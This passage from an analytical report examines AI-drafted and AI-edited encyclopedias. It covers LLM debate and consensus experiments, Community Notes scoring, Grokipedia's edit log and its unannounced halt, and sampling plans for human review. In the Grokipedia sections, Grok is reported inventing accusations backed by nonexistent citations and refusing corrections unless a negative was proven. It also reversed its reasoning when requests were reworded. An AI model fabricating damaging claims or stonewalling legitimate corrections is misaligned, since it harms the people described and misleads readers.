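Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, tested something close to this, without the adjudicator. They created 140 agents from one of two small models, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, and gave each an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The subject was the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its parts have been replaced. They picked it because it has no scientific answer for the models to converge on. At each step the program chose two agents at random.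 One argued for its opinion, and the other could accept the argument and move one point towards that opinion, or reject or ignore the argument.

When opinions were evenly spread at the start, the agents came to agree with whichever statement the researchers gave them, whether it was that the ship remains the same or that it becomes different. Neutral and negative opinions disappeared early, and after about 20 rounds the agents who agreed outnumbered all the others. The researchers also tried starting with two extreme camps, and with a large majority strongly opposed. Consensus behind the statement emerged in almost every setting.

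The two models reached this result differently. Mistral's agents were reluctant to accept any opinion that disagreed with the statement. Llama's agents accepted nearly anything, and some who agreed with the statement moved towards a strongly opposed opinion every time they heard one. Both models' arguments were poor. Nearly half of what the persuading agents wrote contained a fallacy of relevance, in which the premises don't support the conclusion. When the agents started in two extreme camps, only about a fifth of the sentences from Mistral's persuaders were unique, so the camps mostly repeated themselves.

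These models were small and are now old, and agents have little reason to hold firm on a puzzle when they have no sources to consult. Current models may well be harder to sway. But the result still matters for any model that closes discussions. Some requests for comment already fail because the person who starts them uses biased wording, and a model that leans towards the statement in front of it would give that person an advantage.

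Agents give better results when they are not allowed to change their positions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Each model had to defend its assigned answer until the end, so the two could not drift into agreement. Weaker models acting as judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

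Debate before a judge suits questions with an answer in the text, such as whether a court convicted a minister. It is much less clear what the judge should reward when the question is how much space a minority view deserves. The more persuasive debater might win, and nobody could check the text to see whether it should have won.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine keeps the people and automates the drafting. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It works in rounds:

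1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick a winner.
4. The members rate the statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system drafts again with the criticisms in hand, and the members judge the result.

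The members therefore have the last word, although a prediction of their votes decides which drafts they see. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a clear but modest advantage. According to *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025), the groups discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit and immigration, and the machine's statements were clearer and more informative than the mediators' and did not alienate minorities.

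Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles built a related system. A model reads the participants' opinions in a chat and proposes a consensus, which each person accepts or rejects. If somebody rejects it, the model asks why and picks one of five tactics: clarify, summarise, stress common ground, propose a compromise or reframe the question. ChatGPT 4.0 needed fewer rounds than two other models, and its final proposals were closer in meaning to the participants' original opinions.

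Neither system was meant to write an encyclopedia, and some of what makes them good mediators would break Wikipedia's rules. A compromise that everybody in the room accepts may still misrepresent the literature, for example if they all believe in a fringe theory, because due weight depends on sources and not on who is present. Reframing the question until people agree can also hide a dispute without settling it. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. It would be more useful after editors have settled which views and sources belong in an article. A model could then draft wording in which each camp recognises its own position, which is roughly the test that Wales set in 2001.

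Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles cite a version without human participants, called Self-Agreement, in which GPT-3 both generated the diverse opinions and judged how well a proposed agreement fitted them. This is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of volunteers, but the model can find common ground only among opinions it generated.

### Community Notes

X's Community Notes system also leaves the judging to people, but it chooses between texts by formula. Volunteers write short notes that correct or explain posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both rate well. In its core version, which X has published, it predicts each rating as

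rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

*μ* is the overall average, and *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* tends to be. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, and the predicted rating is higher when they have the same sign. *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of note *n* after allowing for viewpoint. X shows a note to everybody if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

The program receives no information about raters' politics. It chooses all the numbers together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier on the *i* terms than on the *f* terms. It therefore attributes patterns in the ratings to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and counts only what remains as a note's general helpfulness.

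Suppose there are two camps of raters, one with *f*ᵤ = +1 and the other with *f*ᵤ = −1. For simplicity, let *μ* be 0.2, let every rater be equally generous, and ignore the penalty. Each camp's average rating is then 0.2 + *i*ₙ plus or minus *f*ₙ, so *i*ₙ is 0.2 less than the midpoint of the two camps' averages.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Camp +1 | 80 raters, 95% say helpful | 50 raters, 70% say helpful |
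| Camp −1 | 20 raters, 10% say helpful | 50 raters, 70% say helpful |
| All raters who say helpful | 78% | 70% |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | 0.425 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A would win a majority vote but fails under the formula, because almost all of its support comes from one camp. If another 1,000 people from camp +1 rated it as favorably, its share of helpful ratings would rise to 93%, but its score would stay at 0.325. In the real system, the penalty makes the number of raters matter a little, but recruiting friends still helps little. Wikipedia's instruction to weigh arguments instead of counting votes has a similar purpose, which the formula achieves without anybody having to read the arguments.

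Requiring agreement from both camps also has a serious drawback. A true note doesn't appear if one camp refuses to accept it, and most notes never reach the threshold. This is tolerable on X, where a post can stand without a note, but an encyclopedia article needs a first sentence even when no version pleases both sides. For the Gaza article, the sentence that calls the events genocide and the sentence that reports a dispute might both have failed to reach the threshold.

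In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes. Developers connect a model that proposes notes, and X labels those notes as machine-written. The notes need the same ratings from the same people as any other note. In a paper that accompanied the launch, researchers from X and several universities suggested training the models on the ratings, so that they learn to write notes that opposed camps accept. They also warned that such notes could become persuasive without being accurate, and that human writers might lose interest.

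The change moves the bottleneck from writing to rating. A program can draft thousands of notes overnight, but each one needs raters from both sides, and the number of volunteers doesn't grow to match. If X accepts more drafts than volunteers can rate, good notes written by people could go unrated too. A machine-written encyclopedia that sent every disputed sentence to human raters would reach the same limit much sooner.

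When people vote on an encyclopedia's paragraphs, maximising their total satisfaction can also exclude a paragraph that most of them want. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) analyses such voting mathematically. Participants propose paragraphs and approve or reject one another's, and a participant's satisfaction is the share of their votes that the document follows. Maximising the total therefore gives each person's votes less weight the more of them they cast. Suppose Ann votes on only one paragraph and rejects it, while Bob and Carol approve it but have each voted on four. Ann's vote has a weight of 1, and Bob's and Carol's have a weight of a quarter each. The paragraph is excluded by 1 to 0.5, although two of the three people want it.

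Finanser and Talmon proved that no rule can always maximise satisfaction and guarantee that the text eventually settles. People can withdraw their votes and cast new ones, so a text chosen by their current wishes can always change. Finanser and Talmon suggest rules that require more support as time goes on, and report that simulated voters, some of them played by language models, converged quickly on a text that satisfied them. Wikipedia instead lets a new consensus overturn an old one at any time, and uses measures such as the three-revert rule to slow the changes.

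### Real and simulated disagreement

All these methods put text in front of critics, but the critics differ in whether the outcome matters to them.

| Method | Who objects | Does the outcome matter to them? | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comment | Wikipedia editors | Yes | Nothing essential |
| Debating agents | Models with assigned opinions | No | Argues, and may decide |
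| Habermas Machine | Members of the group | Yes, since the opinions are their own | Drafts the statements |
| Community Notes with AI writers | Human raters from different camps | Yes, for many of them | Drafts notes, and a formula decides |

People who care about the result have a reason to keep objecting after a polite reply and to look for the source that proves the other side wrong. They also organise campaigns, wear one another out and get banned. Simulated critics cause none of these problems, and they will review obscure articles that no volunteer would look at. But they may share the drafter's blind spots, and in Cau and colleagues' simulations they gave in without a good reason.

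Politically mixed teams produced somewhat better Wikipedia articles, but the people on them had chosen to take part. An operator could test whether simulated critics are good enough by using a few hundred closed requests for comment, all held after the models' training data ends so that the models can't have read them. The agents would get the disputed text and the sources but not the discussion. Editors would then count how many of the arguments that decided each request had also been raised by the agents. The operator could leave routine disputes to simulation if the agents found nearly all of those arguments, and if they kept missing the same kinds, it would know which disputes to take to people.

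## What happens when no editor community stands behind the text

A reader who objects to a sentence on Wikipedia can change it, argue for the change, and look up what other editors decided, even years later. Grokipedia's readers can only ask Grok to make a change. Researchers have followed those requests since the site's launch, producing a fairly detailed record of what happens when a model is the only editor.

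### Grokipedia's edit record

To make a request, a reader highlights a passage, describes the change and gives a source. The article's public log lists the request as "in review", then either "rejected" or "approved" and finally "implemented". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected decisions from a public feed on the site and found that in the first months the median request got a decision in about three minutes.

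Grok can also suggest changes itself. Its suggestions surged in December 2025 and grew to more than three-quarters of the total, according to "Grok Is Now Editing Itself" (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article on the Tow Center's data. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

Grok turns down a third of its own suggestions, so it is doing some checking, and some of the refusals were sensible. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok suggested adding the episode to her entry, then rejected the suggestion because it was a minor personal conflict. A Wikipedia editor could have made the same argument under due weight. But an acceptance rate can't show whether Grok rejects the right suggestions. On 31 January 2026, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned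 in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Files released the day before mentioned Musk several times.

The public feed disappeared next. The Wayback Machine saved a working copy on 12 January and an error page on 5 March. Then, on 14 March, xAI appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia at once, and many requests that the log had listed as approved were now marked as rejected. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, an investigation for the website Lawfare, DiResta and Robertson (2026) traced this to the way the log ties each request to the passage the reader highlighted. When the rewrite altered a passage, the software could no longer find it and marked the request as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive lists ten approved requests from launch week on the entry for the actress Prunella Scales.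 Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

Decisions on correction requests stopped in April. DiResta and Robertson had noticed requests that had gone undecided for more than six weeks, and at first they wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had listed its shares in June. They got no decision, and neither did other readers who had sent the same correction, some the day after the listing. Gil (2026) reported in *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?* that in August the entry still described the listing as a future event.

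To see how widespread the problem was, DiResta and Robertson needed a sample of popular pages. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its most-read pages, so they entered the 10,000 most common title words into its search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages for each word. This produced more than 300,000 pages, of which 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. Grok made no decisions on them after about 24 April. On the entry for ChatGPT, it approved 12 requests that day and left every later one in review. Reviews also stopped on the entry for a second-division football club, so the subject matter doesn't explain the halt. The articles had stopped changing too. The Wayback Machine held copies of about 480 pages from both before and after 24 April, and the text was the same in every pair.

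xAI announced nothing. Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April, so the shutdown seems to have begun inside the company before readers could have noticed it. This also counts against the idea that spam had overwhelmed the system, because a flood of bad requests wouldn't explain why Grok stopped making suggestions first. DiResta and Robertson's own argument against spam is that 97% of the requests carried a tag for factual updates. This is weaker evidence, since the tag gives the type of request and not whether the claim in it is true.

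The sample contained 13,002 suggestions still in review. Most of them probably predate the halt, because people sent an average of 216 requests a week after April, or roughly 3,200 by early August, so nearly 10,000 must have been waiting already. A system can therefore have a median decision time of three minutes and still leave thousands of requests undecided.

| | Tow Center | DiResta and Robertson |
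|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to January 2026 | October 2025 to early August 2026 |
| Source of the data | The site's public feed of edits | Logs on 34,519 of the more-viewed pages |
| Automated share of suggestions | More than three-quarters, after the December surge | 57.8% |
| Share accepted | Two-thirds of Grok's, 70% of people's | 76.5% of factual changes, before the halt |

The two automated shares are compatible, since the lower one also covers the months after Grok stopped making its own suggestions. The acceptance rates are harder to reconcile, because the relabelling in March should have lowered the later rate, but it is higher than the earlier one.

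Adair reported that Grokipedia started updating again in late September 2026, after a pause of about five months, in a new version that xAI labelled 0.3. Grok is again making changes and carrying out readers' requests, and the site is still running as of early December. But in November, Adair found that its articles were often still out of date.

### Charlie Savage's appeals

The New York Times reporter Charlie Savage had to appeal to Grok while the system was still working. His entry contained criticisms that Grok had invented, citing articles that didn't exist. In one, a National Review writer had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively, in a Times article of 30 July, from the plea agreement of the former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith. The plea agreement was real, but neither article existed.

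As an experiment, a reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors, confirm that it was accurate and correct the entry. Belmont was an experienced Wikipedia editor who had already sent Grokipedia over 100 suggestions. Grok refused, calling the request "too vague and broad". Its reply also objected that Savage had published the post personally and might have a motive to counter criticism, and that no authoritative source confirmed the errors.

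Savage found this reasonable as a general policy but impossible to satisfy. If an encyclopedia gives the wrong date for Pearl Harbor, a reader can point to a source with the right one, but nobody publishes an article reporting that an invented event never took place.

Savage got round this with the Justice Department press release, which showed that Clinesmith's plea agreement dated from 19 August 2020, after the supposed article. Belmont added the release to a second request, limited to that accusation, and Grok deleted the passage. Savage carried on alone and eventually got Grok to fix or remove most of the other false claims.

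Savage had to prove a negative because Grok put the burden of proof on the person objecting. Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts it on whoever wants to keep the statement, and editors are supposed to remove unsourced damaging claims about living people at once. Under Wikipedia's rule, Savage would only have needed to point out that the cited articles could not be found, and a program could have confirmed this by trying to open them. So this failure came more from a badly chosen rule, which xAI could change immediately, than from the lack of human editors.

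Other parts of the case are harder to fix. The appeal succeeded because the invented material included an impossible date. If Grok had written only that "critics have accused Savage of selective quotation", there would have been no specific claim to disprove. Unlike many people with false entries, Savage also had a blog that people read and a volunteer helper who knew how to phrase such requests.

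The appeal also put Savage in an awkward position, because Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves. For this reason, Adair has not corrected the weaknesses in Adair's own Wikipedia article. Savage decided that Grokipedia was different, since Grok had to approve each change. On Wikipedia, the subject of an article can stay out of it because somebody else can read the complaint and make the edit.

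### What the volunteers supply

People did report errors in Grokipedia, but 13 accounts made nearly 40,000 of the requests, or 42.6% of all those that came from people. The busiest account sent over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages, an average of about 45 a day from the launch to the halt. More than half of all contributors suggested only one edit. A small core of editors also does most of the work on Wikipedia, according to research on its English, Spanish and Italian editions. But almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, so the loss of any 13 would hardly be noticeable.

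Grokipedia's contributors also could not fix the problems they noticed. Several people knew within a day that the SpaceX entry was out of date, but none of them could change it. When the queue froze, users complained on Reddit and X. One frequent contributor wrote that somebody who appeared to work for xAI had acknowledged the problem but could offer no update. On Wikipedia, any of these people could have corrected the entry, and editors would have carried on if one program had stopped working.

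The edit log was also unreliable because it displayed a status that the software could recalculate later, instead of preserving Grok's original decision. Wikipedia's revision history avoids this problem by keeping earlier versions unchanged after a rewrite. Outsiders discovered the relabelling on Grokipedia only because the Tow Center had copied the feed before it vanished. Without that copy, a contributor whose correction appeared as rejected could not have proved that Grok once accepted it, and a researcher would have calculated the wrong acceptance rate from the current log.

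Readers also had little standing to object. When Savage first appealed, Grok treated the complaint's coming from the person concerned as a reason to doubt it. The only way to contest this was to send Grok another request, and after 24 April that was no longer possible. The Tow Center could not reach xAI for comment. Somebody with a complaint about a Wikipedia article can take it to the article's talk page, a noticeboard for biographies of living people, or volunteers who answer email. None of these guarantees a good outcome, but each puts the complaint before a person who didn't write the text.

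Grok's earlier decisions also didn't settle later ones. In the first appeal, Grok called Savage's blog post unreliable because its author was the subject of the article. In the second, it called the same post reliable for the same reason. The press release may have changed the overall verdict, but it can't explain why authorship counted against the post and then, soon after, in its favour. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a report on the site's request system, describes a similar reversal. Grok rejected a suggestion involving low birth rates as unnecessary, then accepted a similar one with different wording and added the kind of material it had just rejected. Anyone who wants a particular result therefore has a reason to keep rephrasing the request. Wikipedia's consensus can change too, but an editor who reopens a question has to deal with the archived discussion, and other editors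 will usually notice repeated attempts.

Finally, Wikipedia's volunteers can reject the owner's plans. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries after editors objected, as 404 Media reported. Editors can also leave and take the text with them, because the licence allows anybody to copy it. In 2002 a group of Spanish-speaking volunteers did this and founded a rival encyclopedia, largely because Wikipedia's owners had raised the possibility of advertising.

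Nobody on Grokipedia has comparable leverage over Musk. CJR reports that The New York Times found Musk had changed Grok's answers case by case. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project", and had made a similar argument in Tech Policy Press a week after the launch. The evidence that Musk interferes with particular entries is thin. Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia favours his allies, and Grok's suggestion about the Epstein files could have been an ordinary error by a model working from older reports. The halt is a clearer example of what an owner can do alone, since xAI stopped maintaining six million articles without giving a reason or a date for resuming.

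### How communities of volunteers fail

Human editors also overlook invented claims about journalists. In May 2005 an anonymous user wrote in the Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor, that he had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The hoax stayed up for about four months, while most of Savage's false claims disappeared within days or weeks of the first complaint. Wikipedia responded to the hoax by barring unregistered users from creating articles and adopting a stricter policy on biographies of living people, which still applies.

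The Croatian-language Wikipedia failed for much longer. From at least 2011, a small group of administrators used their powers to push articles to the far right. Among other things, the articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The administrators reverted and blocked editors who objected. In 2013, after Croatian newspapers had reported on the problem, the country's education minister advised students not to use the site, but the group stayed in control until 2020.

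The group had captured the procedures that were supposed to restrain it. Editors in the minority could still appeal to NPOV, but the people they were complaining about were the ones who interpreted it. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) attributes the takeover to a combination of three conditions: the edition was a valuable target, its early administrators were slow to share their powers, and it relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. The Serbian edition was similar in size and age and faced similar pressures, but it was not captured.

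Correction came from outside the edition. Volunteers from other Wikipedias discussed the case on a site that all the language editions share, and in late 2020 they banned a leading administrator from every Wikimedia project. Others in the group lost their powers. The Wikimedia Foundation then commissioned an outside expert, whose 2021 report concluded that the group had deliberately distorted articles. The investigators could reconstruct what had happened because an organisation that the administrators did not control still held the revision histories and block logs.

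Grokipedia has the same weakness in a different form. A small group can take over a volunteer edition, but a machine-written encyclopedia is under a single authority from the start, and no larger body of editors can remove that authority. Grokipedia's 13 busiest contributors also had some influence, although Grok had to approve each of their requests. The Tow Center found spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically among the suggestions.

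Organised groups also manipulate large editions. In 2015, English Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered a network of 381 accounts used to create and protect articles for money, mostly about businesses and minor celebrities. Members of the network watched for rejected drafts, then offered to get them published for a fee. Volunteers with access to technical data linked the accounts, blocked them and deleted more than 200 articles. A reader of any single article would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the pattern of accounts across many pages. Somebody could in principle find such patterns in Grokipedia's logs too, but only with a complete and stable copy of them.

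Wikipedia's volunteers are not representative of the public. Wikimedia's surveys have repeatedly found that at least eight in ten contributors are men. Donna Strickland, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, had no English Wikipedia article until the day of the announcement. A volunteer had rejected a draft a few months earlier because it didn't cite enough independent sources. Editors have organised to write more biographies of women, whose share of English Wikipedia's biographies has risen from about 15% in 2014 to roughly 20%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the sources, since articles that follow the due weight rule repeat the omissions of newspapers and reference books.

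In a related complaint about politics, Larry Sanger believes that Wikipedia's editors share a "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive) worldview, DiResta reports. The slant studies give this some support. Wikipedia's early political articles leaned towards the Democrats, though the lean later shrank as the mix of contributors changed. A single model has no such turnover of contributors.

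Backlogs are the most ordinary failure. Hundreds of thousands of English Wikipedia articles carry a tag for unsourced statements, and some of the tags are more than ten years old. A third of the requests for comment in the study of 2011 to 2017 went stale. Volunteers compete in drives to clear queues, which reduces the backlogs but doesn't end them. Grokipedia left 13,002 suggestions in review, even though Grok can review a suggestion in minutes and doesn't get bored. The difference is that Wikipedia's backlogs are public, and anyone can start working through them.

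### Effects on Wikipedia's own editors

A machine-written encyclopedia that has no editors can still depend on another encyclopedia's editors. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that much of Grokipedia's text derives from Wikipedia, so if Grokipedia drew readers and volunteers away from Wikipedia, it would weaken a source it relies on.

Early evidence points the other way. In *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a research review for The Signpost, Bayer and Mitchsavl describe a test by Wake Forest University economists Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf. Leung and Strumpf collected about 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, of which Grokipedia covered only about 170,000 at launch. They paired each covered page with a similar uncovered one in the same field, matching on earlier views, editing history and other features, and compared how the two pages changed after the launch. If a covered page went from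 10 edits to 13 while its partner went from 10 to 11, they would attribute two of the three extra edits to Grokipedia.

Wikipedia pages that Grokipedia also covered gained both edits and views. The gain in edits was larger where the two versions differed more. Leung and Strumpf suggest that a different account of the same person draws attention to the Wikipedia article and gives editors ideas for improving it. They cite an edit that seems to have come about this way.

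The result may not last. Leung and Strumpf measured only the first three weeks, from 27 October to 16 November 2025, when Grokipedia's launch was in the news. They report that Grokipedia had more than two million visits on 28 October and that traffic fell over the following days. Journalists and curious readers were comparing the two encyclopedias, and some probably fixed problems they found on Wikipedia, which they would do less as the publicity faded.

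The link with dissimilar articles may have another explanation. Hadad and colleagues found that Grokipedia was more likely to rewrite pages that had recently been controversial on Wikipedia. Those pages might have attracted more edits anyway, because people were still arguing about them. Matching on past edits removes some of this difference, but a growing controversy can look just like a settled one until the next round of edits.

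ChatGPT seems to have had the opposite effect. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), compared Wikipedia articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, new and popular articles that resembled its output lost more views and edits than those that didn't. Both results would make sense if readers use a machine's text in place of Wikipedia's when the two are similar, and are provoked by it when they differ. This is only a guess from two studies of different products, but if it is right, a close copy of Wikipedia does more damage than a rival with its own opinions.

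Grokipedia is too small to take many of Wikipedia's readers. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, while Wikipedia gets over 15 billion article views a month. Grokipedia's own counters show far higher numbers, including 83 million views of the Barack Obama entry since October 2025. At June's rate, the whole site would get about 80 million visits in a year, so the counters probably include automated requests. The marketing software company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI products' answers, compared with some 25 million to Wikipedia.

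The larger effect probably comes from those AI products, which answer questions without sending the reader to an encyclopedia. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it blamed AI summaries in search results and the growing use of social media for information. This matters for neutrality because editors start out as readers, and people who never open an article can't notice that it gives one side too much space. A fall in readers now might reduce the number of new editors only years later, which a three-week study could not detect.

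## Putting limited human review where it counts

An operator that wants people to judge a machine's articles has to choose which ones they read, because they can't read them all. Grokipedia listed over six million articles by August 2026. Reading each for 30 minutes would take three million hours, or about 1,500 full-time working years. Articles on heavily edited subjects would take longer. They averaged 258 citations in Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample, so checking each citation for one minute would take more than four hours per article. The reviews would also go out of date, since a model can rewrite much of the site at once, as Grok appears to have done in March.

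### What a random sample measures

Reading a random sample of 1,000 articles takes 500 hours, about three months for one person. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share of articles with faults and *n* is the number read. For 1,000 articles it is never more than 3.1 percentage points. The size of the encyclopedia isn't in the formula, so the same sample works almost equally well for 100,000 articles or six million.

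But the reviewers repair only the articles they read. If 30% of the six million articles have faults, the reviewers will fix about 300 and leave about 1.8 million. They can do better by tracing faults to their causes. If 40 of the 300 faulty articles merge two people with the same name, as Grokipedia did with Bill Adair, the operator can fix the step that caused this and rerun it on every biography that might have the same problem.

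A sample can also miss rare but serious faults. If reviewers find no invented accusations of crime in 1,000 articles, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or 18,000 articles. Complaints from the people concerned are a much better way to find such faults.

### Why contested subjects need their own sample

Suppose 1% of the articles are on contested subjects, and 40% of those have faults, against 10% of the rest. The site-wide fault rate is then 10.3%. A random sample of 1,000 articles will contain about ten on contested subjects, so the estimated fault rate for that group will have a margin of error of around 30 points. If a new model doubles the fault rate on contested subjects to 80%, the site-wide rate rises only to 10.7%, well within the margin of error for the full sample. The operator could report that quality was stable even though most of its articles on subjects such as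 abortion and Gaza now had faults.

Reviewers can measure both groups by reading 500 contested articles and 500 others. The margin of error is then about 4 points for the contested group and 2.6 for the rest. To get a figure for the whole site, the operator weights the two results by each group's share of articles, 1% and 99%. That figure is slightly less precise than one from 1,000 articles chosen at random, but the better estimate for contested articles justifies the loss.

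Reviewers can also use the contested sample to measure slant, which is rarely visible in a single article. Suppose they rate 250 biographies of left-wing politicians and 250 of right-wing ones on the Ghent audit's scale from −2 to +2, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The margin of error on the gap between the two averages is 0.14. The Ghent judges' ratings implied a gap of about 0.45 on Grokipedia between politicians one standard deviation to the economic right and left, so reviewers could easily detect a gap that large with this sample.

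Wikipedia's talk pages and reverts show which subjects people argue over. A machine-written encyclopedia has no such record of its own, but it can start with Wikipedia's list of controversial subjects and add articles that get many complaints or that LLM judges disagree about.

The other 500 articles should still be chosen at random, because obscure articles can have problems too. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, said at a panel that AI has made it much easier to write promotional text in an encyclopedic tone. Even obscure Wikipedia articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits quickly, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

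### Following up warning signs

Reviewers can repair far more per hour if a program first points them to likely faults. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Checking each reference for five minutes would take 2,500 hours, a little over one working year. Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, is working with Next on a moderation tool aimed at these content farms (Truong, *IA et faux médias*, 2026).

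A person still has to judge whether a warning sign points to a real problem. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes how volunteers on English Wikipedia's AI cleanup project look for suspicious phrasing, open the cited sources, and then check what else the same editor has added. In an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, the German and French sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. Under Wikipedia's rules, a high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify speedy deletion.

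Reviewing only flagged text can't show how much a checker misses. Wiki Education says it has no good way to assess how much machine-written text its detector passes as human, and a pipeline has the same problem with its citation checker. The remedy is for people to read some of the unflagged text too, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

### Professional editors who set rules for a model

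Reviewers can affect more text by changing the model's rules than by correcting its articles. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, tried this with a Nordic online encyclopedia. The encyclopedia's model answers readers' questions using articles that people wrote, so editors can't approve each answer before a reader sees it.

The researchers held two workshops, each with four senior editors. At the first, in late 2025, the editors worried most about the source material, since some of the encyclopedia's articles were out of date or contradicted one another. They also found the prototype too academic for young readers. But their proposals were too vague to turn into instructions.

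The second workshop, in spring 2026, had the editors do some editing:

1. Before the session, each editor chose three of 20 real answers from the prototype and edited them as usual.
2. The group discussed the edits and listed the values and rules behind them.
3. They resolved contradictions in the list, or decided which rule should win.
4. The researchers showed them four answers written to provoke them. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote like a social media personality, with emojis. Every correction now had to rest on a rule from the list, and if no rule covered it, the group had to change the list.
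5. The group ranked the rules by value and by the effort of implementing them.

The editors ended up with five values, such as a neutral and measured tone, and twelve rules. An answer should open with a summary, define essential concepts and take its examples only from the source articles. It should not address readers directly or make emotional judgments. The provocative answers led the editors to state rules about style that they had not managed to put into words before, even though style had already come up in both workshops.

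Citation checks miss omissions. In one discussion, editors considered a chatbot's answer about a form of neurodivergence that contained nothing false but left out context readers needed to avoid a common prejudice. The editors agreed that it would be very problematic if the chatbot made such a prejudice worse, and one said the answer would have to be longer.

The team then replaced the prototype's chatty style with an impersonal summary and optional detail. This used expert time efficiently. If each workshop and the preparation took a day, the four editors spent about 100 hours. They could have read 200 articles in that time, but the rules they wrote apply to every later answer. Enni and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate or neutral, though. The rules also barely cover how much space to give competing views.

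The editors had influence over the system, but management owns the project and can override the rules without asking them. The two groups' priorities already differ. The editors would accept losing some readers to keep a formal tone, while management cares at least as much about reaching young people. Enni and colleagues propose making the editors formal co-owners, requiring an editorial process before anyone overrides the rules, and repeating the workshops regularly.

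Other Nordic encyclopedias have been more cautious or less open. Norway's Store Norske Leksikon built a chatbot but didn't launch it, because it judged that current models "hallucinate too much". Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin launched one without publishing any rules for how it handles contested topics.

### Wikipedia editors who use models

Before English Wikipedia adopted its ban, Zhou, Cho and Terveen interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models for their edits (*LLMs in Wikipedia*, 2025). The editors' experience ranged from about ten edits to 159,000. They handled a model's output by judging whether it made sense, checking it against sources, and rewriting it to fit Wikipedia's style. One checked every word. Another asked several chatbots the same question and compared the answers, which is a weaker check because chatbots can make the same mistake.

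Experience made a large difference. An editor with 20 years on the site could quickly accept or reject a model's suggestions, but expected a newcomer to "just accept, accept, accept". One newcomer reread a model's text several times without knowing what to remove, until another editor pointed out the problem. Other editors quickly spotted and rejected newcomers' machine-written drafts, but often welcomed the work of experienced users. One praised a copyedit as the best they had ever seen, not knowing that ChatGPT had done it.

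The study relies on 16 people's accounts of their own work, and the researchers did not check the edits. When nobody objects to an experienced editor's machine-assisted text, the text may be good or just hard to recognise as machine-assisted. The accounts of difficulty are more convincing because newcomers were admitting a weakness. They suggest that an operator can't expect hired reviewers with no editorial training to catch the faults in finished articles.

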